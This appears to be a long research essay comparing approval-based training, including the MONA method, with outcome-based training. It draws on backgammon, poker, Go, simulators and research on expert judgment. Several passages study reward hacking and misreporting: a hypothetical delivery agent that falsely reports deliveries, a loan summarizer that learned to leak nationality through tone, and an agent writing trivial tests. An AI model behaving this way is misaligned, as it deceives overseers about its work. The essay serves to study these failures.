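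In notes to a match he played against Kit Woolsey, Jeremy Bagai recalls that traditional backgammon theory favored the split over the slot, the theory of the 1970s and 1980s favored the slot, and the theory of the 1990s returned to the split (Woolsey and Bagai, in *Woolsey-Bagai Match*). According to *Mastering Backgammon*, players in the 1970s decided the matter by looking at results. Advocates of a complex new style became the dominant stars, and their openings became standard.

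Those results were weak evidence about the opening. In another game from the match that Woolsey and Bagai annotated, TD-Gammon estimated an opening 5-1 to be worth +0.021 points with the split and −0.006 with the slot. Luck would hide a difference of 0.027 points a game in almost any player's tournament record. The stars of the 1970s may simply have been better at the complicated positions that followed.

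Players could not settle the question by analysis, as they might in chess. An article in GammOnLine (2000) explains that each turn has 21 possible dice rolls, which makes it difficult to look even a couple of rolls ahead. Players can instead do a rollout, playing the position to the end many times with different dice and comparing the average results. Playing 100 games by hand takes several hours, and 100 is far too few. A computer can play thousands, and Keith notes in *Rollouts of Opening Replies* that luck then plays only a small part.

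Computer rollouts eventually changed the consensus. Mortensen and Bate (1994) discussed rollouts in which a different program, Expert Backgammon, also ranked slotting last. Mortensen wondered whether the program was just bad at that style of play. Some top players objected that slotting leads to more "back games", a kind of defensive position that the programs played badly. In *Opening Rolls*, Woolsey warned about the same weakness and added that the rollouts ignored the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes during a game. Longer simulations reduce the effect of luck but don't correct these other errors. Players kept improving the method, and by 2006 the rollouts in *Rollouts of Opening Moves* used a stronger program, simulated each opening 46,656 times and took over seven months.

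Tesauro describes another case that is closer to a rater's job. In the final of a major tournament in 1988, Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled a double four and made what seemed the obvious move, which three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon later recommended a different move that traditional thinking would have rejected, and that move scored nearly 0.1 points better in its rollout. The commentators had overrated Sylvester's move, at least relative to an alternative they probably did not consider.

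It is hard to tell whether experts misjudged moves more badly in backgammon than in chess, because the backgammon errors are measured in stakes, while the grandmasters' failures on AlphaZero's puzzles came from positions selected to be difficult. Strong backgammon players stayed close to TD-Gammon at first, and Robertie beat it by a single point in a 40-game session in the 1990s. Woolsey thought the program's judgment in unclear positions was far better than his own, but he expected people to do better in some technical positions. The history of slotting suggests that chance makes errors last longer, because players can repeat a slightly inferior opening for years without noticing that it hurts their results.

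Backgammon also offers something close to the experiment that Filan proposed for Go. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025) describes a program that simulates many games after each possible move, making all the later decisions itself, and then chooses the move with the best average result. This method substantially reduced error rates for every player tested, from one that moved at random to TD-Gammon, sometimes by a factor of five or more.

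These simulations supply the scores that MONA's second theorem requires, and they suggest that even a weak player could train a much stronger one if it knew its own prospects accurately. But that accuracy came from playing out the games, and a person rating a business plan can't do the same with the plan.

### Hidden cards in poker

Poker adds private information to chance. A bet can look foolish to someone who can't see the player's cards, and a bluff can be correct even though it loses money whenever the opponent calls. To judge a bet, a rater also has to consider what the player would have done with other cards, because opponents soon learn to recognize a strong hand if the player bets only with strong cards.

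Poker programs have also made bets that professionals avoided. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019, often made "donk bets", in which a player who only called in the previous round opens the betting in the next. Conventional wisdom treated these bets as a mistake. The program's success suggests that professionals were too quick to dismiss them, but it doesn't show how much professionals lost by avoiding them, or whether their errors were larger than those of chess players.

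The players couldn't see each other's cards, but the computer that trained the program had access to all of them. It dealt every hand, could determine exactly who had won and could replay a situation with a different bet. Poker therefore shows what happens when players and raters lack information but the outcome is still measured accurately. In many real tasks, the outcome is partly hidden too.

### Which shortfall grows more

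Hidden information can enlarge both shortfalls, and whether the gap widens or narrows depends on who lacks which information. Suppose a delivery agent can see which of two roads is flooded, but its rater has only a map. The rater approves both roads equally, so approval-based training doesn't teach the agent to use what it sees, and it takes the open road half the time. An explanation from the agent won't help if the rater can't check it, because a claim that the other road is flooded earns the same approval whether or not it is true.

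If customers confirm every delivery, an agent trained on outcomes learns to take the open road and always arrives. With a delivery worth 100, the approval shortfall is 50 and the outcome shortfall is zero, so the gap between them is 50.

Now suppose the agent reports its own deliveries and nobody checks. Driving uses fuel, so outcome-based training favors staying at the depot and reporting success. The approval-trained agent still sets off, because the rater approves of driving, and it still arrives half the time. The approval shortfall remains 50, but the outcome shortfall is now 100, so the gap is −50.

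Occasional checks could reverse this again. If someone checks one report in ten and a false one scores zero, staying at the depot earns an average of 90. Delivering the package earns more as long as the fuel costs less than 10. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest combining a few expensive evaluations, where people see everything, with many cheap ones, where they see only part.

Board games therefore understate the gap when the agent knows more than the rater and someone can measure the result reliably. A medical agent might use scans that its rater can't interpret, while the hospital keeps accurate records of who recovers. Board games overstate the gap when the agent controls what people learn about the result, as with the research write-ups, or when a rater can foresee serious harm that the measurement omits. Chance alone affects how many results outcome-based training needs more than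 it affects what that training can eventually achieve.

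## Cheap simulation and plentiful outcome data

When luck makes single results unreliable, outcome-based training needs more results. A Go program can have almost as many as its developers will pay for, because a computer can play whole games on its own and work out who won. Outside games, a result may take months to arrive, cost a lot of money or come from a situation that will never recur.

### Millions of games in a few days

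AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They then trained a larger version for 40 days. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports how many games were used to train AlphaZero in chess, and Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports the number for KataGo.

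| Program | Self-play games | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| KataGo, main run | 4.2 million | 19 days |

AlphaGo Zero's first run averaged about 19 games a second. A person playing eight one-hour games a day would need almost 1,700 years to play as many games as the whole run.

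*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero's developers used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to play the games that supplied outcome data, and only 64 to train the network on those games.

Training a strong Go program now takes less computing power. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took 41 chip-years. KataGo used a different kind of chip, a graphics processor, and needed about 1.4 processor-years to overtake an earlier superhuman program that had used 74. KataGo's later networks took over 15,000 processor-days, or about 41 years, according to Wang and colleagues. In 2026, Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher, spent about $3,000 on the final training run for a strong Go program. But his program trained against KataGo, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*. AlphaGo Zero's developers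 lacked that advantage.

### How an exact simulator produces outcomes

A simulator takes a situation and an action and computes what happens next. A Go simulator needs only the rules, so a win in simulation is a real win. AlphaGo Zero used simulation to finish games and to choose moves.

The rules determined the winner at the end of each game. Silver and colleagues stored every position from a game together with that game's winner, and trained the network to predict the winner from the position.

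The program also looked ahead before each move, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, or roughly 320,000 over a 200-move game. This search usually found stronger moves than the network chose on its own, so the researchers trained the network to imitate it. The network could therefore learn from every move, even in games the program lost.

Fast simulation also makes it practical to try moves that look bad. KataGo's search occasionally includes random moves during training. Wu noticed that the search could drop a good one because its first evaluation was poor, so he made the search evaluate such moves a minimum number of times. Most were bad, so he removed the extra evaluations from the training data to keep the network from learning to play them.

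That first poor evaluation resembles a professional's first reaction to a strange opening move. But KataGo can check thousands of strange moves using very little compute, whereas an agent running a real business would lose money on every failed experiment.

Lookahead has been harder to use outside games than the final result. Jang points out that a Go search can visit the same move many times and refine its estimate of that move's value, while an agent writing text will almost never produce the same continuation twice. Mathematics has some of the branching structure that a search needs, but Jang thinks a business negotiation has less.

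With plenty of game results to learn from, a Go program can become fairly strong even without lookahead. The program in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* never searched during training, yet it reached the rank of 5-dan on an online platform after five months on seven graphics processors. Its developers could have rotated and reflected each position to get eight times as much data, but did not because they already had plenty.

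### Telling 52% from 50%

Suppose one way of doing a task succeeds 50% of the time and another succeeds 52% of the time. How many trials would reveal the difference? By the usual standards, a test should report a difference only 5% of the time when there is none (5% significance) and should detect a real one 80% of the time (80% power). The number of trials needed for each option is approximately

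*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

With *p*₁ = 0.50 and *p*₂ = 0.52, this gives about 9,800 trials per option, or 19,600 in total. At its average speed, AlphaGo Zero would play that many games in 17 minutes, while a company that launches 20 products a year would need 980 years to reach the same number of launches.

Larger differences take far fewer trials to detect. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 385 trials per option, and telling 70% from 50% takes about 90. Even 90 trials is a lot for decisions such as hiring a chief executive or choosing where to build a factory.

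A Go program can also return to the same position and try the other move. A company that has launched a product at one price can't repeat the launch at another price under the same conditions, because people will remember the first one. Its trials of the two prices will differ in other ways, and it may need still more data to separate the effect of the price from everything else.

A network trained on outcomes applies what it learns in one position to similar ones, so the training does not test each action separately. Training can also make progress through noisy steps. During KataGo's training, a new network replaced the old one if it won at least 100 of 200 test games, though 200 games are far too few to detect a two-point improvement reliably. The noise still has to average out, and in KataGo's case it did so over millions of games.

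The same arithmetic allows a rough comparison between results and a rater's judgment. After *n* trials, the observed success rate is typically off by about 0.5/√*n*. The next table shows how often picking the option with the better record would be a mistake when the true rates are 52% and 50%.

| Trials per option | Typical error | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 44% |
| 100 | 5 points | 39% |
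| 625 | 2 points | 24% |
| 2,500 | 1 point | 8% |
| 9,800 | 0.5 points | 0.3% |

A rater whose estimates are typically off by ten percentage points would also choose wrongly 44% of the time. That rater's opinion is therefore worth about 25 trials of each option. An organization that will only ever see five results would do better to ask the rater, while one that will see 2,500 would do much better to wait for the results. (The comparison assumes that the rater's errors on the two options are independent.)

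Much of the engines' superiority in Go seems to come from many differences about as small as the two-point loss from each wrong choice here. A company might reasonably ignore a loss of this size. An agent with few results to learn from would miss most such differences, and a human rater might miss them too.

### One reward at the end of a long task

Longer tasks require more computation for each result. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated how much more for language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

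A language model first learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training text provides the correct answer for each prediction. Ord estimates that each token supplies up to 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single result, which supplies at most one bit. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or two needs about a million tokens. Reinforcement learning on such tasks could then provide about a millionth as much information as text prediction for the same amount of computing.

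Ord expects the ratio to get worse as developers train agents on longer tasks. He cites the writer Steve Newman, who says that progress is slow when a project lasts a month and yields only one bit of learning.

A result provides a full bit of information only if the agent succeeds about half the time. In a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel emphasizes how quickly the information shrinks when success is rare. An agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts gets about 0.08 bits per attempt, because nearly every result is the expected failure. Self-play avoids this problem because a player wins about half its games against an equally good opponent.

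Even so, game results contain little information. Recording the winners of all 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run would take at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. Most of the information the network learned from must have come from imitating its own search. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site estimates that this supplied hundreds of bits per game.

If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. Wu therefore also trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board, which made learning noticeably more efficient. A company could similarly record which customers left and when, instead of only the year's profit.

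Ord acknowledges that such partial scores could help, and that the figures are only upper limits on what a model can learn. He also notes that a bit about whether an agent completed its task is more useful than a bit about the exact wording of an internet comment.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops that last point into a fuller reply. Reinforcement learning can improve a strong language model substantially in as few as ten training steps. The paper proposes that this is possible because the few bits from success and failure are all about the task, unlike most of the much larger amount of information from predicting text. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though every token then provides a signal, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the number of bits were what mattered.

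Even on this reply, the shortage is real for an agent that has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. An agent that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, so developers first train the model on examples of similar work. The reply also holds only if the reward matches exactly what the developers want. A few well-aimed bits of reward can teach a bad habit just as efficiently, such as writing trivial tests in the MONA paper's coding experiment.

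Ord measures information per unit of computing, but for many tasks elapsed time is a tighter limit. A developer with enough computers can run a thousand month-long programming projects at once and have all the results at the end of the month. Adding computers doesn't help with a thousand month-long medical treatments, because those need a thousand patients.

Approval-based training can begin before a project ends. If a rater scores 100 steps of a month-long project, the first score arrives on the first day. But those scores may contain much less information than 100 independent scores would, because a rater with a mistaken belief will repeat the same error.

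### Tasks whose outcomes nobody can collect

For some work, waiting longer is impractical. In 2022, the research organization Ought made this a central argument for supervising an AI system's process instead of its outcomes. Its examples include predicting the effects of vaccines over decades, setting government policy and planning an institution's future. It argued that gathering outcome data for these tasks is "somewhere between expensive and impossible".

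People already do some work of this kind without outcome data. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched hundreds of similar telescopes succeed.

Ought also compares three ways to train an AI adviser for a business. The first rewards decisions about products and hiring by the company's later returns. The second trains the adviser on decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to examine them thoroughly. The third starts with the supervisor's judgment but uses a statistical prediction of long-term results to choose between options that look about equally good. This third design suits cases where results are scarce, because it uses them only where the supervisor has no strong opinion.

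The best counterargument Ought raises against its own position is the history of machine learning. In image recognition and language processing, researchers first built systems from parts that each had a clear purpose, but systems trained as a whole on the final result later overtook them. Both fields have enormous amounts of data, however, so their history is weaker evidence about thirty-year forecasts.

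The argument for supervising the process also depends on breaking the task into steps that people can judge. Engineers building a telescope can test a hinge and calculate the forces on it, but people changing a government policy may disagree about whether a given step helps, and no test will settle the disagreement soon.

### Letting the rater play the move forward

Simulation can help both raters and outcome-trained agents. A Go professional who is unsure about a move can play it out on a spare board before scoring it. In MONA, designers decide how much simulation the rater may use. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval score, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

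Suppose an agent that runs an online shop proposes cutting the price of its best-selling product, and the owner has to score the proposal.

1. The owner imagines taking over after the price cut and predicts whether it would help them reach the year's profit target.
2. The owner predicts how useful the cut will be if the agent keeps running the shop.
3. The owner asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result.
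4. The owner takes over a detailed simulation of the shop, or the shop itself, runs it to the end of the year and scores the cut by the profit.
5. The agent runs the simulated shop to the end of the year, and the owner scores the cut by what happened.
6. The agent runs the real shop for a year, and the real profit determines the score.

The researchers consider the first method too restrictive for most purposes and used the second in their main language-model experiments.

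The third method brings in more knowledge, but a forecaster may predict success without caring how the agent achieves it. In the loan task, where the agent must not use the applicant's nationality, people betting on the result might notice that a summary hinted at the nationality. They would then predict a high score, and the rater would reward the hint without knowing about it.

With the fourth method, a rater is unlikely to complete a scheme that requires many deliberate, unusual steps, but the agent might steer the rater into completing a simpler one by accident. If the simulator is accurate, the fifth method is almost the same as the sixth, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. An inaccurate simulator gives some protection, because the agent can't learn to exploit what the simulator leaves out.

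In Go, the last two methods are the same because the simulated game is the real game. The fourth would also be unusually powerful there, because playing out each position many times would give professionals the accurate estimates that MONA's second theorem requires. The rules score each game correctly, so professionals would lose nothing by relying on the result.

In the loan task, relying on the result did cause a problem. Farquhar and colleagues tried passing each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and using that decision's score as approval for the summary. Although the agent was still optimizing only one step at a time, it learned to reveal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it.

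Two summaries from the ordinary training runs show how tone can do this. In both, the applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was a Welsh woman, a good risk in the invented data, the summary included a reference to her very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, a bad risk in the data, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income.

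A model trained myopically still has an incentive to influence another model's next decision if that decision determines the score. A person who judged only whether the summary was fair and complete would have no reason to prefer the gloomy version for English applicants.

Rollouts therefore make approval more accurate only if the result at the end is worth having. The more a rater relies on them, the more the approval-trained agent will resemble an outcome-trained one, and the smaller the gap between the two will be, whichever kind of training was ahead. Seeing simulated consequences can still help a rater in other ways, for instance by making flattery less effective.

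### How good are simulators of real work?

Programming comes closest to a board game. A developer can give an agent a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system where it can run code, see what happens and start again after a mistake. Programs run there much as they would elsewhere, so the developer can accurately check whether code passes its tests. But the sandbox usually contains no customers or colleagues, and it can't show whether future programmers will be able to maintain the code. In METR's study, project maintainers rejected much of the code that had passed its tests because they found faults the tests had missed.

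When nobody can write down the rules of a task, developers can train a network, called a learned world model, to predict what will happen next. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, used one to reach expert level in Go, chess and shogi. Ought cautions that MuZero's predictions only need to be useful for choosing winning moves, so they may not describe the game in a form people can understand. A rater might be unable to check such a model even when it works. MuZero also learned its model from an enormous number of games that were easy to generate, and most other tasks lack such data.

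Other people may be the hardest thing to simulate. Developers can have a language model play a customer or a negotiating partner and let an agent practice with it thousands of times a day, but how useful this is depends on whether real people would respond the same way.

Jiang and Wang (2026) report in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* that researchers seldom test this directly. They examined 113 works from 1999 to 2026 on systems that model other agents, and could classify the main evaluation in 106. That evaluation measured task success in 40 works, tested predictions against recorded behavior in 32, and tested whether the system could infer what another agent currently thought or felt in 25.

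The remaining nine measured how a real person responded to an action that the system or the researchers had chosen. Only two of those compared the response with a proper forecast. One predicted how learners would respond to randomly chosen tutoring steps, and the other predicted how much people would trust a robot after watching it succeed or fail. Neither used a language model. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in 25 works that used one and found no such comparison.

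Testing against recorded conversations can be misleading. Negotiators may offer concessions mainly when they already expect a deal. A model trained on their conversations would learn that concessions come before agreements, and might wrongly predict that a concession would rescue a failing negotiation. An agent trained against this model would learn to concede too much.

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment that would avoid this. At a set point in a negotiation, the system would randomly either concede one item or repeat its offer with a justification. The model would forecast beforehand whether the other person would accept, and its forecasts would have to beat both those based only on the conversation and those based only on the move.

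Their audit does not show that language models are bad at predicting people. One author classified all the works while knowing what the team hoped to show, although a second independently checked the decisive cases. Both successful examples turned up only in a later, targeted search, so there may be others. Predicting people well may also not be enough to choose good actions. In the tutoring study, a model that predicted learners better led to a teaching strategy that earned a lower reward.

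An inaccurate simulator produces plenty of results, but they are only a proxy for real ones. An agent can complete a million simulated sales and become very good at persuading the simulated customer. If real customers are harder to persuade, more training may only improve a useless skill, and the outcome shortfall can remain large however many results the simulator produces.

### When results overtake expertise

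AlphaGo Zero's training shows how much the comparison between learning from experts and learning from self-play depends on the amount of data. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. At first, it played better than the self-taught program. The self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours, after up to about 1.6 million games. If the researchers had stopped after a few thousand games, the network trained on expert moves would have been the better player, even in Go.

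The human-trained network imitated moves instead of learning from ratings. Choosing the best-rated move can improve on an expert's own play, so approval-based training might have stayed ahead for longer. But a self-taught program that already knew something about Go would have needed fewer games to catch up.

Scarce data enlarges the outcome shortfall because the agent stops learning long before it finds the best strategy, but it does not directly make a rater worse at judging a proposed action. So the evidence from Go and chess overstates the gap for tasks with few results, where the gap may even be reversed.

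Several things could weaken or reverse this conclusion. Many AI agent tasks are short and frequent. An agent that handles 5,000 customer complaints a day would have enough results in four days to tell a 52% success rate from a 50% one. Agents built on language models also begin with broad knowledge, so they may need far fewer results than AlphaGo Zero did. And if one option is much better than the others, a few dozen trials may be enough to identify it.

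Scarce outcome data can also increase the approval shortfall, because experts learn from outcomes too. If nobody has seen how similar decisions turned out, the rater may be guessing as much as the agent is.

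## How well experts foresee results outside games

Professional Go players get about as good a training in judging actions as anyone. They play thousands of games, learn each result within hours and can go back over every move. They still rejected openings that turned out to be good. People who rate business plans or research proposals see far fewer results, wait much longer for them and often can't tell which decision was responsible. They should therefore misjudge more, which is the best reason to think that the approval shortfall is larger outside games than in Go.

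The argument depends on the judgments being about equally hard, because a little practice may be enough for an easy judgment and no amount helps with an impossible one.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them. The two psychologists agreed on these conditions even though Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong and Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition was excellent.

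Chess meets both conditions, though a master needs about 10,000 hours to learn the cues. Neonatal intensive care can meet them too. Some nurses there could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first say how. Stock picking fails the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. People can still develop expertise where luck affects the results. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because players can learn to recognize a favorable bet.

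*Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between *kind* environments, which provide accurate and reliable feedback, and *wicked* ones, where feedback is absent or biased. One of Hogarth's examples is an early 20th-century physician who often predicted correctly which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. He got quick and plentiful feedback, but it confirmed his false belief that he could detect typhoid early.

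Feedback on proposals is often biased because people see results only from the ones they accept. A manager who approves a bad plan finds out that it was bad, but usually doesn't learn that a plan they turned down would have worked. The argument from Move 37 is about actions that raters underrate, and people who follow a rater's advice will seldom try those actions and discover the error. Go professionals discovered their mistakes about openings only because engines played the moves they had rejected.

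Experts can also be good at one part of their job and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. A good engineer might likewise rate code reliably and product ideas poorly. Experts' confidence is little help in telling which of their judgments are reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt as certain as before about each new candidate.

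### Experience without feedback

People can do a job for years without getting the feedback they need to judge one part of it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI tools. The developers had worked on the projects for an average of five years.

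The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Doing the work hardly changed their opinion, presumably because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the task would have taken without it. They were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size, so a developer trying to choose the faster way of working would on average have picked the slower one.

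AI tools have improved since then. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, in which ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers the data very weak because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It thinks the true speedup is probably larger. So AI may now speed developers up, as those in the first trial believed, but that wouldn't mean their judgment has improved.

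Knowing about past mistakes may make people's estimates more cautious. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents typically estimated that AI had tripled their speed. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

### Unpredictable events and missed patterns

Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting is often cited as evidence against experts. Kahneman and Klein report that its highly educated specialists were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task, because they consider large-scale history too complex to forecast.

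If the events Tetlock asked experts to forecast were unpredictable, his result is weak evidence about the gap, because an agent trained on outcomes couldn't have foreseen them either. Unpredictability lowers the best result any agent could attain with the information available when it acts, so it doesn't by itself increase either shortfall. The approval shortfall grows when there is a pattern to learn and the rater misses it.

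Older research on clinical judgment shows that very simple systems trained on outcomes can beat expert judgment outside games. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with statistical formulas fitted to past results. The experts and formulas predicted things like success at school or whether an offender would commit another crime. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

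The experts erred partly because they were inconsistent. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians looked at personality-test profiles and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then built a separate formula to imitate each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because each formula applied the same rules every time.

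An agent trained on thousands of ratings could have the same advantage over its rater, because the rater's random errors tend to average out, leaving only the consistent ones.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Ratings can be too high or too low overall, rank options in the wrong order, or both. As in Go, the harm comes mainly from ranking errors, but a forecaster's average error doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake.

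*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compares expert ratings of research ideas with expert reviews of the projects that came out of them. The ideas all concerned new ways of prompting language models. Human researchers wrote some of them, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. After experts had rated the ideas, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each a randomly chosen idea to carry out, which took 103 hours on average. Then 58 experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

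The table shows average scores out of 10, before and after the work. The last two columns show how closely the ranking by early scores matched the ranking by later scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Score | AI ideas | Human ideas | Match in order, AI | Match in order, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | 0.08 | −0.15 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
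| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.09 | 0.12 |

The first reviewers overrated the effectiveness of AI ideas by almost 1.9 points and that of human ideas by only 0.05. The AI ideas therefore looked better before they were carried out and worse afterward, although the later difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. Ratings that are too high or too low are harmless only if they are off by the same amount for everything being compared.

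Among the 24 AI ideas, and among the 19 human ones, the early scores hardly predicted the later ones. But with groups this small, a real correlation of 0.4 could easily go undetected. The later scores are also opinions, from four or five reviewers per project, so they are much noisier than the result of a game.

The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed and asked how interesting that would be. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once there were results, reviewers discussed them in almost every review, and they also noticed when comparisons were missing or a method needed a lot of computing.

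*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested only whether experts could rank ideas. Given pairs of ideas from published papers, 25 researchers judged which idea in each pair had performed better on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each of the 45 pairs, each spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, no better than chance. The best-performing experts on each topic were together right on only 27, even though they were selected using these same answers.

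This sample is also small, and the pairs were harder than average. The true accuracy of such a vote could plausibly be from 34% to 63%. Still, the voters were specialists judging ideas in their own field, and the results support the argument that raters outside games do badly.

### Recognizing an idea and predicting its result

Lindner is optimistic because he thinks judging ideas is easier than inventing them, as when a supervisor recognizes a student's good idea. He told Filan that an agent trained on his feedback could become much better at research than he is, and better still if stronger researchers rated its work.

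Kahneman and Klein use a creativity test to illustrate the difference between finding a good answer and recognizing one. People look for a word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few find "sky" quickly, but everyone who hears it accepts it. They add that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters missed, and that weaker players could see that these ideas were right when somebody led them through them.

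In both examples, the listener can check the answer on the spot, but the value of a research proposal depends on an experiment that nobody has run. A supervisor's enthusiasm for a student's proposal resembles the excitement scores that reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues gave before the work was done, and those scores poorly predicted how the work turned out. Recognizing an impressive proposal is easier than inventing one, but it is a different skill from recognizing which impressive proposal will succeed.

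However, a rater doesn't have to foresee results very well to be useful. Suppose a rater scores many proposals, and the scores have a correlation of *r* with the proposals' true values. If both are normally distributed, proposals that score *z* standard deviations above average will have true values that are, on average, *rz* standard deviations above average. The top-rated proposal is therefore expected to have a fraction *r* of the best proposal's advantage over an average one.

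The same assumption links *r* to how often the rater puts two random proposals in the right order:

probability of the right order = ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

Wen and colleagues trained an AI system on the results of earlier research. They tested it on the 45 pairs that the experts had judged and on a larger set of 1,585 pairs.

| Rater | Pairs in the right order | Share of the best idea's advantage |
|---|---|---|
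| Majority of five experts | 49% | about 0 |
| Best expert on each topic | 60% | 31% |
| AI system, same 45 pairs | 64% | 44% |
| AI system, all 1,585 pairs | 77% | 75% |

An agent that followed a rater who is right only 60% of the time would get almost a third of the improvement that a perfect rater could offer. Lindner may therefore be right that approval can make an agent better than its rater, even if the agent misses most of the possible improvement.

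### Time, tools and AI help

The people who first reacted to Move 37 had a minute or two to judge it, without an explanation or a computer. People who rate an AI's actions during its training can have more time, an explanation, a computer and colleagues to consult. The evidence on how much these aids help is mixed.

Voting doesn't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. In the study by Wen and colleagues, each expert agreed with the majority about 75% of the time, yet the majority did no better than chance. The experts did not discuss the pairs, so the result is weaker evidence about the debating team that Lindner has in mind.

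Extra reading can help or hurt a model's predictions. Wen and colleagues gave related papers to a GPT-4.1 that had not been trained for the task. Summaries of whole papers raised its accuracy from 42% to 53%, but abstracts alone lowered it to 39%, partly by biasing it towards older ideas. (The model had to give the same answer with the ideas in either order, so it could score below 50% without being worse than chance.) In *rTaste* (2026), six more recent models proposed small experiments, predicted whether each would succeed and ranked them. Letting a model read and search for itself did not measurably improve on giving it only the original paper and the written plans. Each condition ran only once, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

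Studying past results has helped much more. Training on 6,000 earlier pairs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about chance to 77%. The trained model also reached 63.6% on unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues, which it could not have seen. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% for a much smaller model after similar training. Such training fits MONA's restriction because the rater learns from other people's finished projects and doesn't see the result of the action it is scoring.

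By late 2026, the best general-purpose models could make useful predictions without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing machine-learning programs and ran them all. Five models predicted each new score from the current code, its score and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would raise or lower the score 82% of the time. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the results, so the idea it ranked highest would provide about 70% of the best idea's advantage.

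That figure may overstate how useful the model would be for guiding real research. Half of the ideas came from prompts asking for a change that would make the program worse, and good and bad ideas are easier to tell apart than ideas that are all meant to improve it. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. More reasoning helped the three strongest models but not the other two.

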